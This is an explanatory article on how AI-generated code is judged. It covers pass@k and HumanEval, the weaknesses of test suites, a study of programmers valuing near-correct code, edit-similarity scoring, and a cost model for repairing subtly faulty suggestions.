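# Judging whether generated code is satisfactory to its user: near-correct programs, minor edits and the limits of functional correctness

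## What do "correct" and "satisfactory" mean for generated code?

Code generation is the writing of programs by software, today nearly always a large language model that turns a description in ordinary language into source code. Programmers use these models to autocomplete code in an editor, to answer questions in a chat window, or to carry out whole tasks as agents, which can read a project's files, change them and run the result. People who build or compare these models usually score the code by running it against a set of tests, and code that passes every test counts as correct.

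Whether code is correct is a different question from whether the person who asked for it can use it. Miah and Zhu (2024), in *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools*, argue that the user should decide whether code is satisfactory. A user may be satisfied with incorrect code if a minor edit would fix it, or dissatisfied with correct code that is, for example, hard to read or change later.

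### From unit tests to a score

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems that uses such tests to check the models' code. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the models' training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs, along with a sentence or two on what it should do. In one problem, the model must write `incr_list`, which takes a list of numbers and returns the list with every number increased by one. A unit test for it calls the function on [1, 2, 3] and checks that the result is [2, 3, 4]. The problem also comes with a reference solution, a program known to be correct that people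 can compare others against. For `incr_list`, it is the single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

Strictly, a program is functionally correct if it meets its specification. In practice, it counts as correct if it passes all the supplied tests, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A program that fails one test out of eight scores zero, the same as a program that does not run.

A model can return a different program each time it receives the same request, so a score from one try per problem is noisy. Kulal and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by generating many programs for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed. The measure that grew out of this, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To compute it, Chen and colleagues generate a larger number of programs, n, count the c programs that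 pass, and take

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is the share that pass. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five programs out of ten, and 21 of those picks contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased, coming out too low on average, if the tries are treated as independent draws with the observed pass rate. In this example, that method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. They generated 200 programs per problem to get steady estimates for k up to 100.

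The benchmark's score is an average over its problems, so it doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across them. A model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, 0.30, as a model that solves every problem three times in ten. Their pass@5 scores are 0.30 for the first and roughly 0.9 for the second.

Researchers still use the same formula, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models. For a user, the choice of k matters more than the formula. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of k programs as picked by an oracle who already knows the tests. A programmer looking at autocomplete suggestions has no such oracle and has to read the five programs to find the good one. A pass@5 of 0.92 does not measure that effort, so pass@1 is closer to the user's experience.

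### Why tests replaced comparison with a reference solution

Before tests became standard, researchers mostly compared the text of generated code with that of a reference solution. The common measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation. It counts how many of the short word sequences in the generated code also occur in the reference, and it penalizes code that is too short. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compares such borrowed measures with similarity measures designed for code and with running the program.

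On the `incr_list` problem, a measure of text overlap ranks a wrong program above a correct one. The line `return [i - 1 for i in l]` differs from the reference in only one of 25 characters, but it gives the wrong answer for every non-empty list. A correct program might instead start with an empty list, loop over the numbers, append each one plus one, and return the result, which takes four lines and looks quite different from the reference.

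Any task has a very large number of correct programs, and the reference is only one of them. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for their own model's output, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Later measures such as CodeBLEU also compare the two programs' grammatical structure and the way data moves through them, which helps, but they still rely on a single reference. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports CodeBLEU only as a supplement to pass@k for this reason. Edit similarity, which counts the character changes between a program and the reference, has the same weakness, but it also gives a rough idea of how much repair a program needs.

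Somebody must write tests for every problem. Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that test scores can distinguish between models only if the models pass enough of the tests. In 2022 this requirement limited the use of tests for many models.

Another argument for tests, which Chen and colleagues think may be the most convincing, is that human developers use them to judge code. In test-driven development, a team writes the tests first and defines success as passing them. Even teams that don't work this way usually require new code to pass tests before it joins the rest. But a benchmark score can only partly stand in for a programmer's own verdict, because most teams don't rely on tests alone.

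### Pull requests

On a shared software project, a programmer who wants to change the code usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how this works on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. The programmer makes the changes on a separate copy and submits them. Automated checks run the project's tests, collaborators read the changed lines and comment on them, and the programmer revises. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, merges the changes once the reviews and required checks are in order, but can also send the proposal back or reject it.

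Newer benchmarks take their problems from this routine. SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, draws on twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark turns pull requests into graded problems. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature, that a human programmer has since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It must also pass the regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix and show whether the change has broken something elsewhere. The human programmer's change serves as the reference solution.

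So the benchmark keeps the automated checks from the pull request and drops the reviewer.

### What a user can do with the code

A user who receives generated code can accept it as it stands, edit it, ask again or discard it, and often does several of these in turn. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked what developers did to code after accepting it. Some changed a value or renamed a variable, some tidied the code or altered what it does, and some removed it, occasionally after trying to adapt it. Acceptance is therefore provisional, and a count of accepted suggestions will not match a count of those still in the file an hour later.

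Pass@k evaluates k programs generated from the same request, so it doesn't capture what happens when a user dislikes the first answer and rewrites the request to address what went wrong. Miah and Zhu built their evaluation around this process. A tester rewords the question until the code is satisfactory or ten attempts have been made, and the number of attempts is one of the results. Users also lose time when they discard code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, developers who rejected generated code either tried another prompt or reverted the changes, often after spending time reviewing, testing or modifying the code.

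### Three things to judge

Much of the confusion about whether generated code is "good" comes from people asking different questions. Correctness depends, in principle, only on whether the program meets its specification, and not on anyone's skill or patience.

Usefulness as a starting point also depends on the person. Code is useful in this sense if working from it is less trouble than writing the program oneself or asking again, and an expert and a beginner can reasonably disagree about the same ten lines. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had developers grade short programs from 0 to 4 on how helpful each was in solving the problem. This scale measures usefulness, so a grader can give a fairly high mark to a program that does not work.

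At the end of a pull request, a maintainer decides whether the code is ready to ship. It will become part of a particular project, where other people will read it, change it and depend on it. Miah and Zhu score several qualities that matter here, including conciseness, readability and structure, but only in answers to textbook exercises.

Software testers have long made part of this distinction. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course outline for a widely held testing certificate, separates verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs where they work. It also names an "absence-of-defects fallacy", the belief that a system will succeed because it has passed verification. A team can test every requirement, fix every defect it finds and still deliver a system its users do not want.

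A study that asks about one of these things and a study that asks about another may seem to conflict when both are right. (Graders also differ when they answer the same question, which is why studies report agreement statistics.)

### Two verdicts on one program

Another HumanEval problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python positions start at zero, so for [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. Here are four programs a model might return, with the two verdicts on each.

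| | Satisfactory to the user | Not satisfactory to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes all the tests** | One clear line that adds up the right numbers. The user accepts it. | The right sum, from sixty lines of nested conditions that colleagues will have to maintain. The user asks again. |
| **Fails at least one test** | One clear line that looks at positions 1, 3, 5 instead of 0, 2, 4. The user changes one digit. | Code that returns the largest number in the list. Repairing it means writing it afresh, and the user discards it. |

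A pass@k score counts the programs in the top row, whichever column they are in. The program in the lower left is near-correct, because it fails the specification, returning 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1], but a small change fixes it. Whether the user is satisfied depends on whether they notice the error. A user who reads the line and sees the wrong digit has saved some typing, but one who pastes it in unread adds a bug to their code.

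### A test suite is a sample

Passing the tests does not guarantee that a program meets its specification, because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. A list of three 32-bit integers can take about 8 × 10²⁸ different values, and a HumanEval problem has seven or eight tests. ISTQB lists as principles that testing everything is impossible except in trivial cases, and that tests can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

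One result is that wrong programs can pass their tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example in which a program must maintain two lists, A and B, through a series of operations, one of which copies B into A. The program uses `A = B`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. The line should be `A = B[:]`, which makes a copy. The program passed all sixteen tests selected for it because none of them copied a list, changed one of the two and then checked the other. A more thorough set of eight tests included that sequence, and the program failed four of them. Official test suites have such gaps too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) documents hundreds of buggy submissions that official suites had accepted.

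The list-copying program is also near-correct, since each faulty line needs only three more characters. A failed test would have prompted the user to look for the fault, but the program passed its tests, so the user has no reason to look.

Tests can also fail a program that meets its specification. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites, where a date-picking form crashed if someone submitted an extremely large year. The issue called for the crash to be fixed but did not specify what the form should return instead. The test passes only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". A sensible fix would be to return whatever the visitor typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but this would fail the test. In a case from OpenAI, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the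 original pull request but not in the problem description. A working fix that uses any other name fails at the import, before any checks run.

The programmer who fixed the issue wrote these tests to confirm that one fix, so their narrowness is not a sign of carelessness. As OpenAI observes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, confirming one fix is a different job from setting a standard that any valid solution could meet. To tell the two kinds of test apart, Aggarwal and Hu suggest imagining competent developers who know the project and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and asking whether every correct fix they wrote would pass.

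A test that is too weak is easier to identify than one that is too strict. One wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. When a program fails, the program may be wrong or the test may be too strict, and someone has to consult an informally worded specification to decide which. Loosening a strict test can also let wrong programs pass, so the revised test needs checking for both kinds of error.

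Better tests would move some programs to the right row of the table, but they would not change which column a program belongs in. Even a flawless test suite would fail the program with one wrong digit, which its user is happy to fix, and would pass the sixty lines of nested conditions.

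## Why do programmers value some code that fails its tests?

Programmers seem to judge generated code largely by how much work it leaves them, so they can see value in code that fails its tests. The main evidence comes from *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023), in which professional programmers rated code from the language models of 2022. They rated 42% of the failing programs as at least somewhat useful.

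### How the study worked

The problems, tests and reference solutions came from HumanEval. Two sizes of Salesforce's CodeGen and three versions of OpenAI's Codex generated the code. The researchers wanted code of varied quality, not a ranking of the models. They took one program from each model for each problem, as in pass@1.

The participants were 49 software engineers who used Python at least a few times a year, recruited by emailing a random sample of engineers at a large technology company. Of the 49, 59% had never used an AI programming assistant. Each participant worked through twelve problems on a website for a $50 gift card, and the five who were best at telling correct programs from incorrect ones earned another $50.

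For each problem, participants saw the task description, the unit tests and two programs labelled A and B. One was the reference solution and the other came from a model. They then answered three questions, each on a five-point scale, and could not go back to change an answer.

1. **Accuracy.** Do the two programs do the same thing? The participant did not yet know which program was which. Since the reference solution is correct, the answer shows whether the participant believes the generated program is correct too.
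2. **Value.** The website now revealed which program a model had written, and asked how useful it would be to someone trying to solve the task. At the top of the scale, the participant "would definitely accept it and use it as a starting point". At the bottom, they would not even want to see it.
3. **Effort.** How much work would it take to turn the generated program into a correct solution similar to the human one?

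"Value" in this study therefore means usefulness as a starting point. Nobody asked the participants whether the code was ready to ship.

The researchers dropped three participants who answered unusually fast and did worse than chance on the accuracy question. The remaining 46 gave 552 sets of ratings on 290 programs. Most programs had two raters, and the analysis averages their ratings.

The two raters gave the same rating half the time and were at most one point apart in three-quarters of cases. The average gap was 0.89 points. These figures imply that when the raters differed by more than a point, they differed by about two and a half points on average, more than half the distance from the worst rating to the best. Two people picking ratings at random would match 20% of the time, with an average gap of 1.6 points, so the participants clearly shared some standard. But real ratings bunch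 together, which produces some matches by luck, and Dibia and colleagues do not correct for this.

### How often did failing code seem useful?

Of the 290 programs, 77 passed their tests and 213 failed. Only 2 of the passing programs (3%) had an average value rating below 3 ("somewhat useful"). Among the failing programs, 90 (42%) scored 3 or higher. Dibia and colleagues see this as confirming earlier interviews and observations by Weisz and colleagues, who found that programmers using AI to translate code could get considerable value from imperfect output.

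On these problems, passing the tests was a very good sign that a programmer would find the code useful, but failing them was a much weaker sign that the programmer wouldn't. Dibia and colleagues suggest that tests could serve as a filter for a coding assistant meant to interrupt people only with worthwhile suggestions. The filter would also discard many suggestions that people would have liked.

The 42% is not an estimate of how often failing code is useful in general, because the researchers oversampled one kind of problem. They were most interested in problems where the test results and the program's similarity to the reference solution disagreed. For the largest model, a version of Codex called Davinci2, this happened on about 30% of HumanEval's 164 problems, or roughly 49. The researchers aimed for 20 problems where Davinci2's program passed but looked unlike the reference, 20 where it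 failed but looked similar, and 20 from the remaining 115 or so, where the two measures agreed. They used the same 60 problems for all five models. Disagreements therefore made up two-thirds of Davinci2's programs in the study, compared with about 30% on the whole benchmark.

The share of failing programs that programmers find useful can depend on the mix of failures. Suppose programmers find 60% of failing programs useful when the programs resemble the reference solution, and 20% when they do not. If programs that resemble the reference make up 55% of failures, programmers find 42% of all failing programs useful. If such programs make up 30%, the overall rate is 32%, even though programmers judge each kind the same way.

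Averaging two ratings also hides some disagreement. A program rated 1 by one person and 5 by another averages 3, so it counts among the 90 even though one of them rejected it.

Someone might also value a failing program because they did not notice the fault. The participants could read the tests but did not see the results. Their accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Part of the shortfall arises because a five-point rating can't perfectly match a pass-or-fail result, but some of it is probably error. A participant who missed the fault would have rated the program as equivalent to the reference, very useful and in need of no repair. Dibia and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 programs were rated by people who knew the code was wrong. The 42% therefore mixes programs that people liked despite a fault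 with programs whose fault they overlooked.

### Is it the effort that counts?

Value ratings correlated more strongly with effort ratings (0.94, on a reversed scale where 5 means no effort) than with accuracy ratings (0.87). The 95% confidence intervals, 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.84 to 0.90, do not overlap. Dibia and colleagues conclude that effort is at least as important as accuracy for predicting value, and that saving effort may matter even more to programmers.

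Accuracy and effort are hard to separate, because a program that seems correct also seems to need little work. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.86. This figure can be combined with the correlations of value with accuracy and with effort to calculate partial correlations, which show how closely two ratings move together when the third stays the same. Value and effort still have a correlation of about 0.76 among programs with the same accuracy rating, while value and accuracy have a correlation of only about 0.35 among programs with the same effort rating. This is what one would expect if programmers cared about correctness mainly because it saves them work.

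The questionnaire probably exaggerates the difference, though. People answered the accuracy question before they knew which program came from a model, and the value and effort questions one after the other once they knew. Neighbouring questions on similar scales tend to get similar answers. The value question also described usefulness in terms of a good starting point, which is close to asking about effort. So the study is good evidence that expected effort matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that it matters more than accuracy.

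Participants in the study also only estimated the effort of repairing the code, without making the repairs, and they had a correct solution on the screen that they could compare with it line by line. A programmer at work has no reference solution and must discover that the code is wrong, find the fault and check the repair, which can take longer than typing the change.

Some older evidence suggests that wrong generated code is often easy to fix. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier comparison between students and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The students got more answers right, but Copilot's wrong programs were easier to repair than the students' were.

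However, developers seem to have limited patience with generated code in their own projects. Liang and colleagues found that developers abandoned 31% of accepted suggestions within fifteen minutes. They mostly kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it, with few cases in between, and in 36% of cases their own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. The records don't include tests, so it is unclear how many of the deleted suggestions were near-correct, but they are consistent with people being willing to make small repairs and not large ones.

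### Two programs that are nearly right

Dibia and colleagues illustrate their finding with a HumanEval problem in which a program must return how many digits of an integer are even and how many are odd. For 123 the answer is (1, 2), and for −12 it is (1, 1).

The reference solution, which Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) reprint in *From Output to Evaluation*, removes any minus sign with Python's `abs()` function and turns the number into text. It then converts each character back into a digit and checks whether that digit is even. The generated program did not remove the minus sign. Without that step, the text for −12 begins with "-", which Python cannot convert into a digit, so the program stops with an error. The generated program works for every number that is not negative.

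A programmer can fix the program by changing `num` to `abs(num)`, which adds five characters. The program fails its tests, but Dibia and colleagues list a human preference of 0.9 for it, out of a maximum of 1. The mistake is easy to make. In an example from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another model leaves out `abs()` on its first attempt at the same problem and adds it on the second.

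The first version of the study, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value of AI-Pair Programmers* (2022), opens with a different example, a function called `is_anagram` that should check whether two words contain the same letters in a different order. The generated program checks that the words have the same length and that each letter of the first occurs somewhere in the second, but not how many times each letter occurs. Given "aab" and "abb", it returns True, because both words have three letters and "a" and "b" both appear in "abb". The right answer is False, since the first word has two a's and the second only one.

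This fault is also quick to fix once someone has seen it. The programmer can replace the condition `char not in b` with `a.count(char) != b.count(char)`, which compares how often the letter occurs in each word. But the fault is much harder to see than the one in the odd-and-even program. That program crashes on −12, which is one of the examples in the problem description, and the error message points to the line that failed. The anagram program gives the right answer for both examples in its description, "listen" with "silent" and "listen" with "silen", so a user who tried only those two would conclude that it worked.

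Both programs are good starting points for someone who knows about the fault, but the anagram program is worse for someone who doesn't, because it will keep giving wrong answers without warning.

### Giving partial credit

If programmers value code by the effort it saves, a score could give failing programs partial credit according to how much repair they need. Dibia and colleagues tried to estimate this from the text alone, using edit similarity:

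edit similarity = 1 − lev(gen, ref) / max(len(gen), len(ref))

Here gen is the generated program, ref is the reference solution and len is the length in characters. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Identical programs score 1.

The body of the odd-and-even reference solution is about 190 characters long. Removing `abs()` from it takes five edits, which gives an edit similarity of 1 − 5/190, or 0.97. The model's program had an edit similarity of 0.93, or about 13 edits, so more than half of the measured distance probably came from harmless differences such as spacing or variable names.

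The combined score adds the test result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and cuts the total off at 1:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Every passing program scores 1, whatever its edit similarity, and every failing program scores its edit similarity. The odd-and-even program scores min(1, 0 + 0.93), or 0.93. Dibia and colleagues compare this to hinge loss, which is used to train classifiers and penalizes a wrong answer more the further it is from being right, but doesn't penalize answers that are safely right.

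The table shows how each measure correlated with the programmers' ratings. BLEU is the measure of shared word sequences from machine translation.

| | Value | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The 14% improvement that Dibia and colleagues report is the rise in correlation with value ratings from 0.61 to 0.70, divided by 0.61. (The rounded numbers give closer to 15%.) It does not mean that the combined score is right about 14% more programs. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for, so test results account for about 37% of the variation in value ratings and the combined score for about 49%.

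That is a real gain for such a simple formula, but the sample has many cases where tests and text disagree, and a second measure can add the most in those cases. The gain could well be smaller on an ordinary sample. The researchers also devised the formula after looking at these ratings and did not try it on new ones. Since the formula has no adjustable numbers, they had little room to fit it to the data by accident. They describe it as a first attempt.

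The weak result for edit similarity surprised Ahmad and colleagues. They had chosen it as a stand-in for effort, but passing the tests tracked the effort ratings better. One reason is that edit similarity compares code with a single reference, while the user only needs to reach the nearest program that works. They give another solution to the odd-and-even problem, in which a model removes the minus sign with an if-else statement that takes four extra lines. This program is correct and needs no repair, but its edit similarity to the reference is only a little over 0.7, while the version that crashes on negative numbers gets 0.97. The combined score corrects this particular mistake, because the longer program passes its tests and gets 1.

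Dibia and colleagues divided the programs at the median edit similarity. Failing programs in the lower half mostly received low value ratings, so edit similarity helped identify code that programmers rated low. Failing programs in the upper half received ratings across the whole scale. The researchers suggest that anyone with a limited budget for human graders should spend more of it on the upper half, where the automatic measures are least informative.

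Edit similarity does not measure how serious an error is. The `incr_list` program that subtracts one instead of adding it has a combined score of 0.96, which is higher than the odd-and-even program's score, even though the latter works for every number that is not negative. Similarly, suppose a 200-character function should refuse a request if the user is *not* the owner of a file. Leaving out `not` and the space after it removes only four characters, so the function scores 0.98 even though it refuses the owner and lets everyone else in.

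Program length also distorts edit similarity. Five missing characters lower the score of a 190-character program to 0.97, but that of a 1,900-character program only to 0.997, even though the user will usually have more trouble finding the mistake in the longer program.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoid part of the problem by inserting small faults into correct programs. They therefore know the smallest repair in advance and can measure how far any other repair goes beyond it, which is not possible for a program that a model has written from scratch. When they asked models to fix the faults, even strong ones such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote much more than necessary, including when the result passed its tests. So a user who asks a model to fix a five-character fault may get back a lot of changed code to read, even though a minor edit would have been enough.

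The choice of score can change which model looks better. Suppose model A solves 50 problems out of 100 and its failures have an average edit similarity of 0.3, while model B solves 45 and its failures average 0.6. Model A has the higher pass@1, 0.50 to 0.45, but model B has the higher combined score, 0.78 to 0.65. Dibia and colleagues recommend the combined score for deciding which model to offer to programmers, and the separate measures for diagnosing a model's faults. However, which model is better to offer depends on whether B's near misses are like the odd-and-even program or like the function that lets strangers in, and the combined score does not distinguish between them.

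### Newer models and larger tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need harder problems, because current models solve nearly all of HumanEval. The original researchers tried to use functions from real GitHub projects, but the models sometimes reproduced solutions word for word, apparently from memory, and even experts often could not judge a function without the code around it.

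The closest recent studies address somewhat different questions. *Beyond Pass@k* reports a score for readability, style and ease of review, based on annotations by 120 developers. Across six model families, the score has a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. That figure compares whole models, so it isn't comparable with the 0.61 for individual programs, and it doesn't show what developers think of code that fails. *SWE-IF* (2025) is more similar to the combined score. Across 31 models, a mix of test results and how well the code followed non-functional instructions predicted human preference better than either did alone. However, following such instructions is unrelated to how easy a failing program is to repair. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) pairs tests with a survey of developers. It uses larger programs from GPT-4.1, Claude and DeepSeek, most of which would not run until someone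 intervened.

Recent models still produce near misses. *IDE-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents that work on software projects inside a code editor. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each passed 91.7% of the tests on all five attempts. Since no attempt passed every test, each model's pass@5 for the task was zero. The models had built the main function correctly and most likely missed a detail of the output format or an unusual case.

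The benchmark's developers conclude that many such failures would not be complete failures for a working programmer. They also warn against assuming that 91.7% means the job is nearly finished. The remaining 8.3% can take far more than 8.3% of the work, and it often involves formatting, ordering, off-by-one counts, or a requirement that appears only in the tests.

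## When does nearly right code cost more than it saves?

Typing the correction is usually the quickest part of repairing a near-correct program. Before that, the user has to notice that something is wrong, find the line responsible and work out why it fails. Afterwards they have to check that the correction works. In the list-copying program described earlier, the correction adds only three characters, changing `A = B` to `A = B[:]`. But the user sees a wrong number in list A after a later step that should have changed only list B, and the code for that step is correct. To trace the number back to the copying line, they need to know that two names in Python can refer to the same list. A user who hasn't seen this before could spend an afternoon on a bug that someone familiar with it might fix in a minute.

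Users have to check generated code even when it is right, because they don't yet know that it is. Mozannar and colleagues, as summarized in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, found that programmers using GitHub Copilot spent more than half their time on activities connected with the assistant, and a substantial part of their time reviewing and adapting its suggestions.

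### A simple model of the cost

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose a generated program contains one fault, and let

- W be the time the user would need to write the program themselves,
- R the time they spend reading and checking the generated one,
- F the time they need to fix the fault once they have noticed it,
- q the chance that they miss it, and
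- L the time a missed fault costs later.

The user always pays R. They then either find the fault and pay F, or miss it and pay L. On average, using the code pays if

R + (1 − q)F + qL < W

With W = 20, R = 4, F = 3 and L = 60, all in minutes, a user who misses the fault one time in ten spends an average of 4 + 2.7 + 6 = 12.7 minutes on the generated code, a saving of about seven. If they miss it three times in ten, the average rises to 4 + 2.1 + 18 = 24.1 minutes, and writing the program themselves would have been faster. The break-even miss rate is q = (W − R − F) / (L − F), which is 13/57, or about 0.23.

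The table changes one number at a time.

| | Cost at q = 0.1 | Cost at q = 0.3 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12.7 | 24.1 | 0.23 |
| The fix takes no time (F = 0) | 10.0 | 22.0 | 0.27 |
| A missed fault costs four hours (L = 240) | 30.7 | 78.1 | 0.05 |
| The user could write the program in 8 minutes (W = 8) | 12.7 | 24.1 | 0.02 |
| The user would need an hour to write it (W = 60) | 12.7 | 24.1 | 0.93 |

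The size of the edit makes little difference with these numbers, since even a fix that took no time would leave the user worse off at q = 0.3. The time later lost to a missed fault and the time the user would have needed without help matter far more. A programmer who could write the code in eight minutes would benefit from generated code only if they missed almost no faults.

Careful reading can save more time than it takes. If four extra minutes of checking cut q from 0.3 to 0.1, the total falls from 24.1 minutes to 16.7.

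The model assumes that the user's own code has no faults, which makes writing it look quicker than it is. If they would leave an equally time-consuming fault in their own program one time in ten, writing it takes 20 + 6 = 26 minutes on average, and the break-even point rises to 0.33. The model also leaves out the user who reads the generated code and discards it, who spends R on top of W. L often falls on a colleague or a customer, in which case the person who accepted the code can feel that it saved time.

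### Engineers repairing imperfect translations

Early interviews suggested that programmers might tolerate faulty output. In *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Weisz and colleagues showed software engineers a machine translation of code, with an error in the translation, to start a discussion about whether such output was useful. Many thought it was, and one said it would be much easier than retyping the code by hand. Some also spotted errors without being asked to look. But the engineers were only giving opinions about the tool and did not have to finish a job with it.

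In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) had 32 engineers at IBM translate two data structures from Java to Python, one alone and one with help from a translation model called TransCoder. The engineers had 30 minutes for each, which the researchers knew was too short to finish. Some received one machine translation and others five, and the researchers also varied their quality. All the translations needed work. The share of methods (the separate functions that make up the data structure) that passed their tests ranged from 11% in the worst translations to two-thirds in the best.

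Engineers made 0.31 errors per line of code when they had the translations to work from, compared with 0.63 when working alone. About half of their methods worked with the translations, and just under a third without them. Since the time was fixed, these results show a gain in quality and completeness but don't measure time saved.

The mix of errors also changed. The researchers counted missing code and missing documentation as errors, and multiplying their percentages by the totals gives about 275 such omissions without AI and about 70 with it. Mistranslated statements, such as a wrong condition or assignment, rose from about 110 to about 280, partly because the programs written with AI help were more complete and so had more statements to get wrong. A wrong condition is harder to notice than a missing method, so the engineers ended up with fewer errors in total but more of the kind that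 someone has to search for.

The participants were only moderately good at repairing the translations they received. Seventeen of the 32 finished with a lower error rate than their best translation, six finished within the range of their translations, and nine did worse than their worst one. The improvements averaged 0.11 errors per line, and the losses 0.04. But *Better Together?* reports no net improvement over the machine translations in the share of methods that passed their tests. Much of the advantage over working alone seems to have come from starting with a nearly complete program, and less from finding its faults.

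Many participants never ran their code, though running it would have exposed many of the errors. One made the code worse by deleting documentation that the instructions had asked for.

When asked directly, the engineers said the translations made the work easier and faster. But on a standard workload questionnaire, they rated the task about as demanding, effortful and frustrating as it was without AI.

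Engineers with five translations produced no better results than those with one, and they found the work less pleasant. They rated their frustration at 9.1 out of 20, compared with 4.9 for those with one, and their mental demand at 14.1, compared with 10.4. In the cost model, each extra translation adds to R.

### Faults that the tests do not catch

The IBM engineers could have found many of their errors by running the code. Faults that pass the available tests are harder to find. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) examines such faults in the output of automated program repair tools, which take a program that fails a test and search for a change that makes it pass. Eladawy and colleagues call a suggested change deceptive if it passes the tests without properly fixing the defect.

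The study's 40 participants were graduate students and senior undergraduates in computer science, and each worked on four debugging tasks. The tasks came from nine real defects in open-source Java projects, such as a missing `return` or a missing check for an empty value. The researchers excluded any defect that would take more than 30 minutes to fix or require changes in several places, so the right repair was always small. For each task, participants had either the project's tests alone or the tests and a suggested fix. Some suggestions were correct and others deceptive, and participants did not know which.

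When the suggestion was correct, 93.3% of participants repaired the defect. When it was deceptive, 67.5% submitted a patch that passed the tests but did not fix the defect. Compared with having only the tests, a deceptive suggestion cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 65%. This would lower a 50% chance of success to about 26%.

Correct suggestions from a repair tool raised the odds of success by 14,000% and made debugging faster. The increase in odds does not mean that participants succeeded 141 times as often, because odds climb steeply as the success rate approaches 100%.

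The suggestions don't account for all of the 67.5%, because participants also submitted eleven patches of the same kind in sessions without a deceptive suggestion. But if we take 0.675 as a rough value for q and keep the other original numbers in the model above, using the generated code would take about 45 minutes, more than twice as long as writing the program.

Participants did rate the deceptive suggestions as lower in quality than the correct ones, but a vague sense that something was wrong was apparently not enough to stop most of them. Eladawy and colleagues also found no evidence that programming experience helped people recognize a deceptive suggestion. That finding may not extend to more experienced developers, because all the participants were students, with a median of six years of programming but less than two years of Java. A maintainer of one of those projects would know what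 the code is meant to do and might well have noticed more.

The experiment also can't show whether such tools help on balance. The researchers chose defects for which the tools had produced both a correct and a deceptive suggestion, so the mix doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs at work. For comparison, they cite figures from Facebook, where developers judged 48% of the patches from the repair tool SapFix to be correct but still changed half of the correct ones by hand.

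### Measured time

In a 2022 study of 24 programmers by Vaithilingam and colleagues, most preferred working with Copilot, although it did not clearly help them finish faster or complete more tasks. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* attributes this preference to having a good starting point. The time savings were especially doubtful when the generated code was poor.

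In another experiment with Copilot, Peng and colleagues asked developers to build a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot were 55.8% faster. The task suited Copilot because many published examples of web servers exist and the new code did not have to fit into existing code.

METR's 2025 trial tested the opposite situation. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

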